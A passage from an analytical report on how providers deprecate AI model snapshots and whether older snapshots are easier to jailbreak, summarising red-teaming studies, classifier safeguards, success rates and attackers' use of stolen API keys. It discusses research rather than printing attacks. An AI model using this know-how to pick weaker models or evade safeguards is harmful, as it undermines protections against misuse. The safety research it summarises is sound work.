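| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 182 | 12 |
| gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 | Nov 10, 2026 | Feb 10, 2027 | 92 | 10 |

The two GPT-4 snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared in 2023 each lasted at least three years. Newer snapshots last about half as long or less. OpenAI deprecated gpt-5.4-nano 198 days after the date in its name and gave six months' notice, so the notice period makes up nearly half of the snapshot's life. Six months is generous, but customers now receive notice soon after they finish moving to a model.

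OpenAI's notice has also varied more than Anthropic's. In March 2023, it gave users of its early Codex programming models three days' notice, although it later listed one of those models, code-davinci-002, again with a shutdown date in January 2024. Users of gpt-4-32k got a year's notice.

OpenAI's notice of October 14, 2026 is the hardest to reconcile with the current rules. OpenAI announced that it would shut down two snapshots of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on January 14, 2027, 92 days later. None of these is a preview, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are hard to class as specialised variants, since OpenAI sold both as general-purpose models.

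The six-month rule was already in force. It appears in the version of OpenAI's list from July or August, and on October 1, two weeks before the GPT-4o notice, OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5.1. OpenAI doesn't say when it adopted the rule. Its practice had looked similar since at least April 2025, when it gave three months' notice for o1-preview and six for o1-mini. The rule's only exception is for safety or compliance, and OpenAI doesn't cite it in the entry for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. On a plain reading, OpenAI gave these customers about half the notice it had promised. The replacement it recommends for all five snapshots, gpt-6-luna, was only three weeks old.

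OpenAI also changed the rule during the autumn. In the earlier version, the three-month class covered only specialised variants of generally available models, and the examples didn't include image models. OpenAI gave six months' notice when it deprecated two image models in June 2026. The current version puts image models in the three-month class, and OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for gpt-image-2 in November. OpenAI has also removed a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forces an early retirement.

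Providers can also postpone shutdowns. OpenAI scheduled gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, a text-to-speech snapshot, for shutdown on July 23, 2026. Participants in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, saw it disappear from the list and then return. OpenAI now lists it as still working, with a shutdown date of January 6, 2027. Customers who rushed to replace it by July could not have known they had more time.

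### Google's automatic replacements

Most other providers return an error for a retired model, but Google increasingly sends the request to a newer one. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash and announced that requests for them were already going to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its changelog contains no earlier warning for either model. Gemini 3.5 Flash had been generally available for 142 days, and Gemini 3.7 Flash for 56.

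Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 as its most capable model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's changelog, records that Google deprecated it on December 1 and will send its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. That is 14 days' notice for a model that will have been available for 63 days. Someone replying to a developer in *Model deprecations and replacements*, a thread on Google's forum, had said that stable Gemini models typically follow "a strict 12-month lifecycle", which was a fair guide to the older models but no longer is.

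Automatic replacement keeps a customer's software online, which may be better than an error for a simple chatbot, but it defeats the purpose of pinning. After the switch, Gemini 3.8 Flash answers requests for gemini-3.7-flash, as if the pinned name were an alias. A developer who misses the announcement may notice only that the answers have changed. The price can also change, because Google charges the new model's rates.

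A replacement model may not accept requests written for the old one. Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on November 2 and began sending their requests to newer models 29 days later, on December 1. Google warned that the newer models have incompatible settings, including the loss of temperature and the other sampling controls, so some customers could get errors despite the automatic switch. On September 18, 45 days before the announcement, Google had written that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would continue "until further notice".

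In *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, a thread on Retell AI's forum, a representative of the voice-agent company explained that Google had set a shutdown date of June 17, 2026 for the model, and that Retell had moved its customers to Gemini 3.0 Flash on May 2 to be safe. Google later published October 16 as the date, but by July some developers were getting errors that the model was "no longer available", as they reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*. One wrote that an application was completely offline. These errors may have been a fault or an early restriction on access, since others in *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404* got a message that a related model was closed to new users. Google kept serving Gemini 2.5 Flash until December 1, seven months after Retell moved its customers off it.

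Google has also missed the two-week minimum for previews. It announced on February 26, 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and did so 11 days later, on March 9. The name then pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Microsoft also replaces models automatically, but it publishes the schedule in advance and lets customers with standard deployments opt out. If they set the "NoAutoUpgrade" option, their requests return an error once the model is retired. Otherwise, the change can be large. For example, when some GPT-4o deployments ended on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved them to GPT-5.1. Customers who pay for reserved capacity have to migrate their deployments themselves.

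### Different dates for the same model

The table compares models' retirement dates on their makers' own APIs with those of AWS and Microsoft, using Microsoft's schedule from about June 2026.

| Model | Maker's own API | Cloud platform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | Jul 21, 2025 | AWS in Canada: Nov 27, 2026 | 494 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Oct 28, 2025 | AWS in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore: Nov 13, 2026 | 381 days later |
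| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jun 15, 2026 | AWS, most regions: Oct 14, 2026 | 121 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2026 | AWS in the US: Jan 8, 2027 | 156 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov 30, 2026 | AWS: Apr 8, 2027 | 129 days later |
| GPT-5 | Dec 11, 2026 | Microsoft: Feb 6, 2027 | 57 days later |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Jan 14, 2027 | Microsoft: Oct 1, 2026 | 105 days earlier |
| GPT-4.1 | Jan 14, 2027 | Microsoft: Oct 14, 2026 | 92 days earlier |

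In the extreme case, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3 after 17 months, but AWS kept it available in one region for another 16. A study that used only the makers' retirement dates would be badly wrong about how long old models stay available.

The cloud platforms don't always give more time, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show. Microsoft has also shortened its schedule for newer OpenAI models, from 18 months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 12 months for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Microsoft plans to retire GPT-5.2 on December 12, 2026, although OpenAI has not announced a shutdown date for it.

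AWS also breaks its own notice rule in some regions. According to the dates it lists, several older Claude models entered their notice period between October 10 and 15, 2026 in regions such as Mumbai, São Paulo and Canada, and reached end of life on November 13 or 27. Customers there got 31 to 43 days' notice, though AWS promises at least six months. Providers could charge more from the first day of the notice period, though AWS promises at least three months before that. Most other regions had their full six months earlier in the year, so customers who followed news about the models as a whole had more warning than the regional dates suggest.

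Official sources sometimes contradict each other. Anthropic runs the service on Microsoft's Foundry and says its own retirement dates apply there. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, but Microsoft's schedule listed October 19. The schedule may have been out of date, but a customer who relied on it would have expected 75 more days of access. Anthropic emails only customers who use a model through its own API, and tells everyone else to check which dates apply to them.

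Some providers restrict access to a model before its retirement date. AWS closes a model to new customers when the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A business that runs a model once a month to prepare its accounts could lose it months before the official date. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and applies this rule by subscription, so an existing customer's new subscription doesn't qualify. Databricks serves deprecated models only to customers who used them in the 30 days before the announcement. These restrictions also keep out anyone who opens an account to use an old model, whether to misuse it or to repeat an experiment.

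### Aliases, fine-tuned models and apps

An alias usually disappears with its last snapshot, as gpt-5 will. Anthropic states this in its recent notices. For example, the retirement of claude-opus-4-5-20251101 includes the undated name claude-opus-4-5. OpenAI's April 2026 notice was less clear because it listed the alias gpt-4-turbo without the dated snapshot behind it. A participant in *Deprecation notice* complained that customers had to assume the snapshot was going too. OpenAI later added the snapshot to the list.

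A provider can also retire an alias before it retires the dated snapshots of the same model. OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, which served the GPT-4o version tuned for chat, on February 17, 2026, with 91 days' notice. VentureBeat reported at the time that other versions of GPT-4o would remain in the API, and the dated snapshots did remain available.

Shutdowns are a more serious problem for customers with fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on a customer's own examples, for instance to make it answer in a company's house style. The resulting model combines the provider's weights with the customer's changes and runs only on the provider's machines. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as their base model. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4o will therefore lose that model on January 14, 2027, and can't simply apply the changes to a newer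 model, because its weights are different.

OpenAI used to be more lenient with fine-tuned models. When it deprecated gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in November 2023, it wrote that fine-tuned models built on it were "not affected by this deprecation". OpenAI shut down the base model in September 2024, but according to a list compiled by a participant in *Deprecation notice*, the fine-tuned versions were due to last until October 23, 2026.

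Today's customers will also struggle to rebuild what they lose. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and even active customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. In July 2026, the same participant listed the models that would remain after the shutdowns announced by then. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were marked as supporting fine-tuning, and OpenAI has since scheduled all four to shut down eight days after the service closes.

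Microsoft gives fine-tuned models a separate, longer schedule. It will keep running fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until October 1, 2027, a year after it retires the base model, and existing customers can train new ones until at least April 2027. On Bedrock, customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models during the notice period but can't start new fine-tuning.

Consumer apps usually drop models on a shorter timetable. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later, and that nothing would change in the API for now. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had promised substantial notice of any future removal after an earlier attempt to remove GPT-4o caused a backlash. GPT-4o's last snapshots will stay in the API for 11 months after most ChatGPT users lost the model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, but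 developers will be able to use it for more than a year after that. News that a company has "retired" a model often concerns only its app, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model is leaving the API.

### What binds a provider to its dates

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their notice periods in their developer documentation, which either company can edit at any time. Neither company's deprecation policy cites a contract term entitling customers to compensation if it retires a model early. Large customers may have negotiated firmer terms privately, but ordinary developers have little to rely on beyond the company's wish to keep its customers.

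Providers have some reason to respect this wish, because one that often withdrew models without warning would lose business to more stable competitors. One participant in *Deprecation notice* responded to OpenAI's April list by planning to move to Mistral or to models with downloadable weights. But the threat to leave is weaker than it looks, because the customer would still have to rewrite and retest the software, and no major provider keeps hosted models indefinitely.

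The contract terms that are public commit providers to less notice than their documentation does. ConductAtlas, which records companies' terms of service, quotes a clause that lets AWS "change, discontinue, or deprecate" any Bedrock model "at any time with notice". The clause doesn't specify how much notice, so the 31 days that AWS gave in some regions would satisfy it, although the documentation says six months. Microsoft refers customers to its Azure terms for emergency retirements, which it may carry out with shortened notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

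Google Cloud, the business platform on which Google also sells Gemini, comes closest to a contractual promise. *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* states that a deprecated service remains available for at least the period set in the platform's terms of service. But the policy covers only the services, features and products listed in those terms, and withdrawing one model isn't the same as withdrawing a service. The deprecation listed on that page, for part of a programming toolkit, came with a year's notice, far more than Google has given for its recent models.

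Providers also differ in whether they apply new notice terms to models already on sale. When AWS replaced its 12-month minimum with separate terms for each model, it applied the new terms only to models launched on or after September 7, 2026, so existing customers kept the terms under which they had chosen their models. OpenAI applied its shorter notice period for image models to gpt-image-2, which had been on sale since April, so customers who chose that model in the summer expecting six months' notice got three.

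Customers who need a guaranteed date have to negotiate one. OpenAI directs them to its sales team, and AWS lets them make private arrangements with a model's maker. Microsoft refuses requests for an extension.

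## Whether older snapshots are easier to jailbreak

Most snapshots remain available for a year or more, and their makers usually release several newer models in that time. On average, older models have been easier to jailbreak than newer ones from the same company, at least with well-known attacks. There are clear exceptions, and who made a model can predict its resistance better than its age. Resistance also depends heavily on filters that the provider can change without changing the snapshot.

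### Trained refusal and outer filters

The refusal behavior trained into a snapshot is fixed at release, but the provider can change the safeguard classifiers around it at any time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its real-time classifiers, which are also language models. Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted categories, generated example conversations for each, and trained the classifiers on them.

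A provider can update a classifier quickly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and retrained the classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, although Anthropic warned that deploying one could take days. The update also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

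An old snapshot behind a well-maintained filter may be harder to misuse now than it was at launch. Without a filter, it can only become easier to misuse, as people find and share new jailbreaks.

A filter can add a lot of protection. Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its classifiers by getting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that widely known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models without such classifiers. The production classifiers may be weaker than the ones in the challenge, because Anthropic made them smaller and set them to block fewer legitimate requests.

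The protection is also narrow, because at launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. For other harmful requests, such as help with fraud, the only protection was the model's training to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found similar differences between subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributed the difference to companies investing in protection against only some harmful requests. A newer model may therefore be much better protected in one subject and no better in another.

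### Claude models with and without classifiers

Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which sets the protections it must have. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that every model before Claude Opus 4 had been under ASL-2, which requires training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-2 also calls for automated detection of misuse, but Anthropic introduced real-time classifiers with ASL-3.

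Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, but only Opus 4 had the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models explains that Opus 4 had done much better than earlier models on tests related to biological weapons, and that Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help someone with basic scientific training. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need the same protection. The decision therefore depended on how much harm a jailbroken model could do, and Anthropic didn't claim that Sonnet 4 was harder to jailbreak.

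Anthropic could have put the classifiers in front of older models too. Before Opus 4 went on sale, it paid outside testers to attack the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7. But it had decided that Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3 protection, and it sold the model under ASL-2. Unless Anthropic extended the classifiers later, its customers could choose for more than a year between two models of the same age, one with this filter and one without. It retired both the filtered and the unfiltered model on June 15, 2026.

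The system card also compares how well three models are trained to refuse forbidden requests. Anthropic used StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark in which an attacking model tries several known kinds of jailbreak on each request. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. Anthropic ran the test without the ASL-3 protections, so the classifiers don't affect the results.

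| Model | Classifiers at launch | Extended thinking off | Extended thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | No | 31.95% | 10.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | No | 6.71% | 2.24% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Yes | 18.21% | 2.24% |

Jailbreaks succeeded about a fifth as often on Sonnet 4 as on Sonnet 3.7, which was only three months older. This is good evidence that a new release can be trained to refuse much more robustly than the one it replaces.

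With extended thinking off, Opus 4 complied with nearly three times as many requests as Sonnet 4, although the two models were the same age. Sonnet 4, which had no classifiers, therefore had the stronger trained refusal on this test. The test did not focus on the weapons questions that Opus 4's classifiers were built to block.

Extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason for longer before it answers, mattered as much as the model's generation. Sonnet 3.7 with the setting on was jailbroken less often than Opus 4 with it off. A customer who switched from that Sonnet 3.7 setup to that Opus 4 setup would have had a newer model that was easier to jailbreak, at least before a classifier was applied.

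The gap between generations also disappears when requests don't include a jailbreak. Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests. Sonnet 3.7 responded harmlessly to 98.96% of them, Sonnet 4 to 98.99% and Opus 4 to 98.43%. With the ASL-3 protections on, the figure for Opus 4 rose to 98.76%.

### GPT and Llama models under the same attacks

A company's tests of its own models usually cover only two or three releases. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models using the same attacks and scoring. Eight were OpenAI GPT models, including the two downloadable gpt-oss models, and four were Llama models, also downloadable.

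Huang and colleagues wrote 60 forbidden questions, ten each on harassment, hate, illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They put each question through 11 published attack methods, for 660 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. When they asked the questions directly, none of the 12 models answered any of them.

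Their results appear as heatmaps with one rate for each model and method. For each model, the table gives the average of the 11 rates and the rate for the most effective method. The models in each family run roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Average of 11 methods | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 25.0% |
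| GPT-4.1 | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.3% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 5.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 7.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 4.7% | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed less often on newer models, and that the trend is especially clear within a model family. The average success rates for the GPT models mostly support this. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027, average between 9% and 14%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 average between 5% and 7%, so the older models that customers can still use are roughly twice as easy to jailbreak by this measure. The decline isn't steady, because GPT-4.1 was easier to jailbreak than the older GPT-4o.

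The Llama results don't show the trend. The average rises from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, then falls back to about the Llama 2 level with Llama 3.2. These differences are small enough to be chance, since Llama 2 had 33 successes in 660 attempts and Llama 3.2 had 31.

An average may also be the wrong measure, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can try several methods and keep using the one that works. The most successful method worked on 38% of the 60 questions for GPT-5.2 and 25% for GPT-4o. The difference of eight questions could be chance, but it gives no reason to think GPT-5.2 is safer against someone who has found the right attack. A single method produced 23 of the 35 successes against GPT-5.2 and was also the most successful against GPT-4.1.

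The figures for OpenAI's hosted models include the effect of any filters the company was running. The heatmaps also use undated names such as "GPT-4o", which has had more than one snapshot, so they can't show whether snapshots sold under the same name differ.

### Old attacks and small models

Researchers had published all 11 attacks in this comparison before OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, so OpenAI could have trained its newer models to resist them. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out before most of the attacks existed.

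Huang and colleagues also used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini whenever a method needed a model to help write its attack prompts. They then sent the same prompts to all 12 models. An attacker who adapted the prompts to GPT-5.2 would probably have succeeded against it more often.

The results for individual methods suggest that this matters. One method succeeded on 48% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18% with Llama 2, but never worked on the other ten models. Another succeeded on 22% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28% with GPT-5.1, so it still worked on a newer model, although its success rate with GPT-5.2 was lower, at 13%.

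How much this weakens the evidence depends on the attacker. Someone who copies a well-known jailbreak from the internet will have more luck with an older model, whatever the reason. For an attacker skilled enough to develop a new method, the averages probably exaggerate the advantage of using an older model.

The effect of a model's size can also be mistaken for an effect of its age. Huang and colleagues point out that small models sometimes fail to follow a complicated attack and give a muddled answer, which counts as a failed jailbreak. This may be why Llama 2, a small model from 2023, has about the same average as GPT-5.2. The similar averages are therefore not good evidence that Llama 2 is as well protected.

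In another recent test, size had the opposite effect. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks on eight downloadable models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. For the three models with up to 31 billion parameters, the rise was about 21 percentage points, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed on average. Maple and colleagues call the finding tentative because they tested so few models.

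The two studies may disagree because they score answers differently. MLCommons looks at whether an answer legitimises or enables harm, so an incomplete answer from a small model could count against it, while JailMeter requires a complete answer. Under either scoring method, comparing an old small model with a new large one can't isolate the effect of age.

### Different standards of success

The choice of scoring method can change a success rate far more than a new model generation does. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini did not obviously refuse an attack prompt. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 73 answers (22%) were complete enough to count as successes. The existing JailbreakRadar method would have counted about 305 (92%), and StrongREJECT's method about 26 (8%).

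The result can also depend on the grading model. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's method with GPT-5.1 as the grader instead of GPT-4o mini, the method identified none of the successful jailbreaks, because GPT-5.1, the more capable model, applied the same strict instructions more strictly.

Other researchers have found the same problem. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) rescored an attack with a reported success rate of 93% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and got 69% using a stricter method. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that the scoring systems in use misrepresented how well attacks work.

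Rates from different studies can't be joined into a single trend, because the studies score responses differently. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that one jailbreak worked on the March version of GPT-4 in 78% of attempts, but they counted any direct answer as a success. Comparing that figure with JailMeter's 5.3% for GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models became 15 times safer. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the same scoring applies to every model. For instance, Anthropic's three StrongREJECT results may all be too low, but the large gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 is harder to explain by scoring alone.

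### How long it takes to break a new model

Some tests avoid the problem of old attacks by measuring how long skilled people need to find an attack that works. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A UK government announcement of that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Davies gives the figures as 10 minutes and seven hours, over six months.

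This is the strongest evidence that an older model can be much easier to break than a newer one. A tester who can adapt to each model resembles a determined attacker more closely than a fixed list of published methods does. Most snapshots stay available for well over six months, so customers can usually still buy access to a model six months older than the latest release.

Davies presents this result as the improvement in some models, so it shows how large the gap can be but gives little evidence of its typical size. The testers also eventually broke every system they tried. An attacker with a free day could therefore have broken either model, although seven hours of skilled work would deter many people who would spend 10 minutes.

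Davies also compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with their general capability and found only a weak relationship. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that the gains came from engineering work on safeguards, not from the models becoming more intelligent. A more capable model released without that work may therefore be as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor.

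### Successive models from four companies

The most recent comparison of hosted models is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers tested seven models through their makers' APIs in two rounds, in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 chosen by an expert. The test set had 360 harmful requests, split equally among five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

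Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only on those that did well. They ran most of the models at or near their highest reasoning setting, which they say generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
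|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: none found | Claude Fable 5: none found |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: none found | GPT-5.6 Sol: none found |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3: fewer than Grok 4.5 in the random search | Grok 4.5: 63 in the random search, 385 with expert guidance |
| Google | Not tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 in the random search, 231 with expert guidance |

The Grok results show that newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 improved in biology, where ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

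The test showed no difference between generations for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could have missed one. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work is probably below about 0.4%, and two models below that level could still differ a great deal. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Their automated scoring missed about 24% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels, so it may also have missed a few universal ones.

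The older models in the test weren't very old, either. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were their companies' latest publicly available models when Timm and colleagues tested them, two weeks before testing the newer ones. The results show that a model's protection isn't necessarily outdated as soon as its successor arrives, but they don't show how well GPT-4o, or any other snapshot near the end of its life, would have done.

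### Differences between companies

FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Those two models were therefore at least 50 times as expensive to jailbreak as Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 240 times as expensive as Grok 4.5. Differences between generations from the same company were far smaller in this test.

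In the UK figures, by contrast, the gap between generations is larger than the gap between companies. Davies said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours, a tenfold gap, compared with 40-fold between generations. The UK and FAR.AI figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Institute timed skilled testers and FAR.AI priced an automated search with known techniques. The 40-fold improvement may also have been unusually large.

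Even the smaller of these gaps between companies makes a release date a poor guide to how well a model is protected. A customer who replaced GPT-5.5 with the newer Grok 4.5 in July 2026 would have moved from a model with no known universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test to one with hundreds.

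## The argument that old snapshots stay reachable too long

The case for retiring old snapshots sooner rests on five premises:

1. Older snapshots are easier to jailbreak than the models that replace them.
2. Attackers can find the old snapshots and choose to use them.
3. The answers attackers get are worth having, even though older models are less capable.
4. The provider can't fix the weakness from outside, for example with a better filter, while leaving the snapshot in place.
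5. Earlier retirement would really end the attackers' access.

If all five premises are true of a snapshot, its provider is leaving open a weak point that it could close by moving customers to the replacement. Such a move is a safety migration. If any premise is false, retiring the snapshot early does little to prevent misuse. The argument works for some snapshots and some kinds of harm, but its main weakness is that attackers usually have other models to turn to.

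### The exposure window

The exposure window is the period when an older snapshot can still be used after a better protected replacement has launched. It ends when requests to the older snapshot start to fail.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the window would run from September 29, 2025, the date in the name of its successor, Sonnet 4.5, to June 15, 2026, when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. That is 259 days, or about two-thirds of Sonnet 4's life. Anthropic sold both models for 197 days before announcing an end date for Sonnet 4, and the notice period took up the remaining 62. If Anthropic had given its minimum 60 days' notice on September 29, the window would have ended on November 28, 2025. On AWS, Sonnet 4 remained available in most regions until October 14, 2026, which made the window there 380 days.

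All these figures assume that Sonnet 4.5 was better protected. If it wasn't, the period when both models were on sale was not an exposure window.

A provider's notice rule also sets a minimum length for the window. Even if OpenAI deprecated a main model on the day it launched the replacement, customers would keep access to the old one for six months, unless OpenAI used its exception for safety or compliance.

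### Finding and reaching a weaker model

Older models have been easier to jailbreak on average, though FAR.AI's results for Grok were an exception. Someone who wants earlier retirement can ask for it only where tests show a clear gap between the old snapshot and its replacement, as Anthropic's did for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. This position is easier to defend, but it requires testing each pair of snapshots instead of setting a fixed age limit.

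Attackers can easily find old snapshots, because providers publish the exact names that customers need for pinning. Getting access can be harder for an attacker without an existing account, because AWS, Microsoft and Databricks close ageing models to new customers.

Some attackers avoid this obstacle by using other people's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The malware queried a language model, probably with stolen credentials. The May 2026 edition describes a China-linked group that used software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

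Credentials are also easy to obtain. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte describes a year-long search of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different API keys. Many of the files may have been harmless, but anyone who extracts a working key can send requests as its owner. A long-standing customer's key would get past a rule that excludes only new customers.

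### What an older model can still do

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model's answer is useless. The security company Netskope reports in *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* that it got GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to write malicious code, but that the code was ineffective. In one test, Netskope asked GPT-4 for a script to detect whether a program is running on a virtual machine, a check that malware uses to hide from analysts.

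Those models are much older than the snapshots now approaching retirement, and many harmful tasks don't require the latest model. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 led to a direct test of this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all eight could write the same demonstration. They included GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model then about eight months old.

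Anthropic had an interest in this result because it made the company's newest model look less dangerous. The flaws were also minor, so the test doesn't show that old models can help with serious attacks.

The result supports the claim that an older model can help an attacker, but it also weakens the case for early retirement, because if eight models can do a task, withdrawing one leaves the attacker with seven. An old snapshot adds the most danger when it can do a task that is too hard for the models attackers can easily get elsewhere.

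### Fixing the weakness from outside

A provider can't retrain a pinned snapshot, but it may be able to block a jailbreak without retraining. Anthropic dealt with the Fable 5 jailbreak by training a new safeguard classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had the classifier ready when it restored the model 19 days after the order.

When the classifier blocks a suspicious request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, presumably because that model can do less harm. The argument for early retirement instead treats the older model as the dangerous one.

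Anthropic could put a similar classifier in front of any old snapshot it still serves, but it would have to decide that the protection outweighed the disruption to customers. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers who pinned an old snapshot to keep their software stable would notice such a change, even though the weights stayed the same.

Providers may also give less attention to older models. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that "will no longer receive updates", but doesn't specify whether this includes updates to its classifiers. No model on its current list has that status. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. If it hasn't extended the rule to older models, it has less evidence when someone misuses one of them.

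Google's response to misuse has the same limitation. After its security team found attackers using Gemini, Google strengthened "both classifiers and the model itself", according to the November 2025 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group. A better classifier can protect every version, but customers on a pinned snapshot don't get the improved model.

A provider can therefore keep an old snapshot from helping with biological weapons, without changing the model, if it keeps a good classifier in front of it. This doesn't stop fraud if no classifier covers fraud, but an attacker who wants a fraudulent email probably has many other models to choose from.

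### Access after the retirement date

A model can stay available after its maker retires it, as Sonnet 4's extra four months on AWS show. The dedicated capacity that OpenAI sometimes offers after a shutdown matters less, because getting it means negotiating with OpenAI's sales team, which few attackers would want to do.

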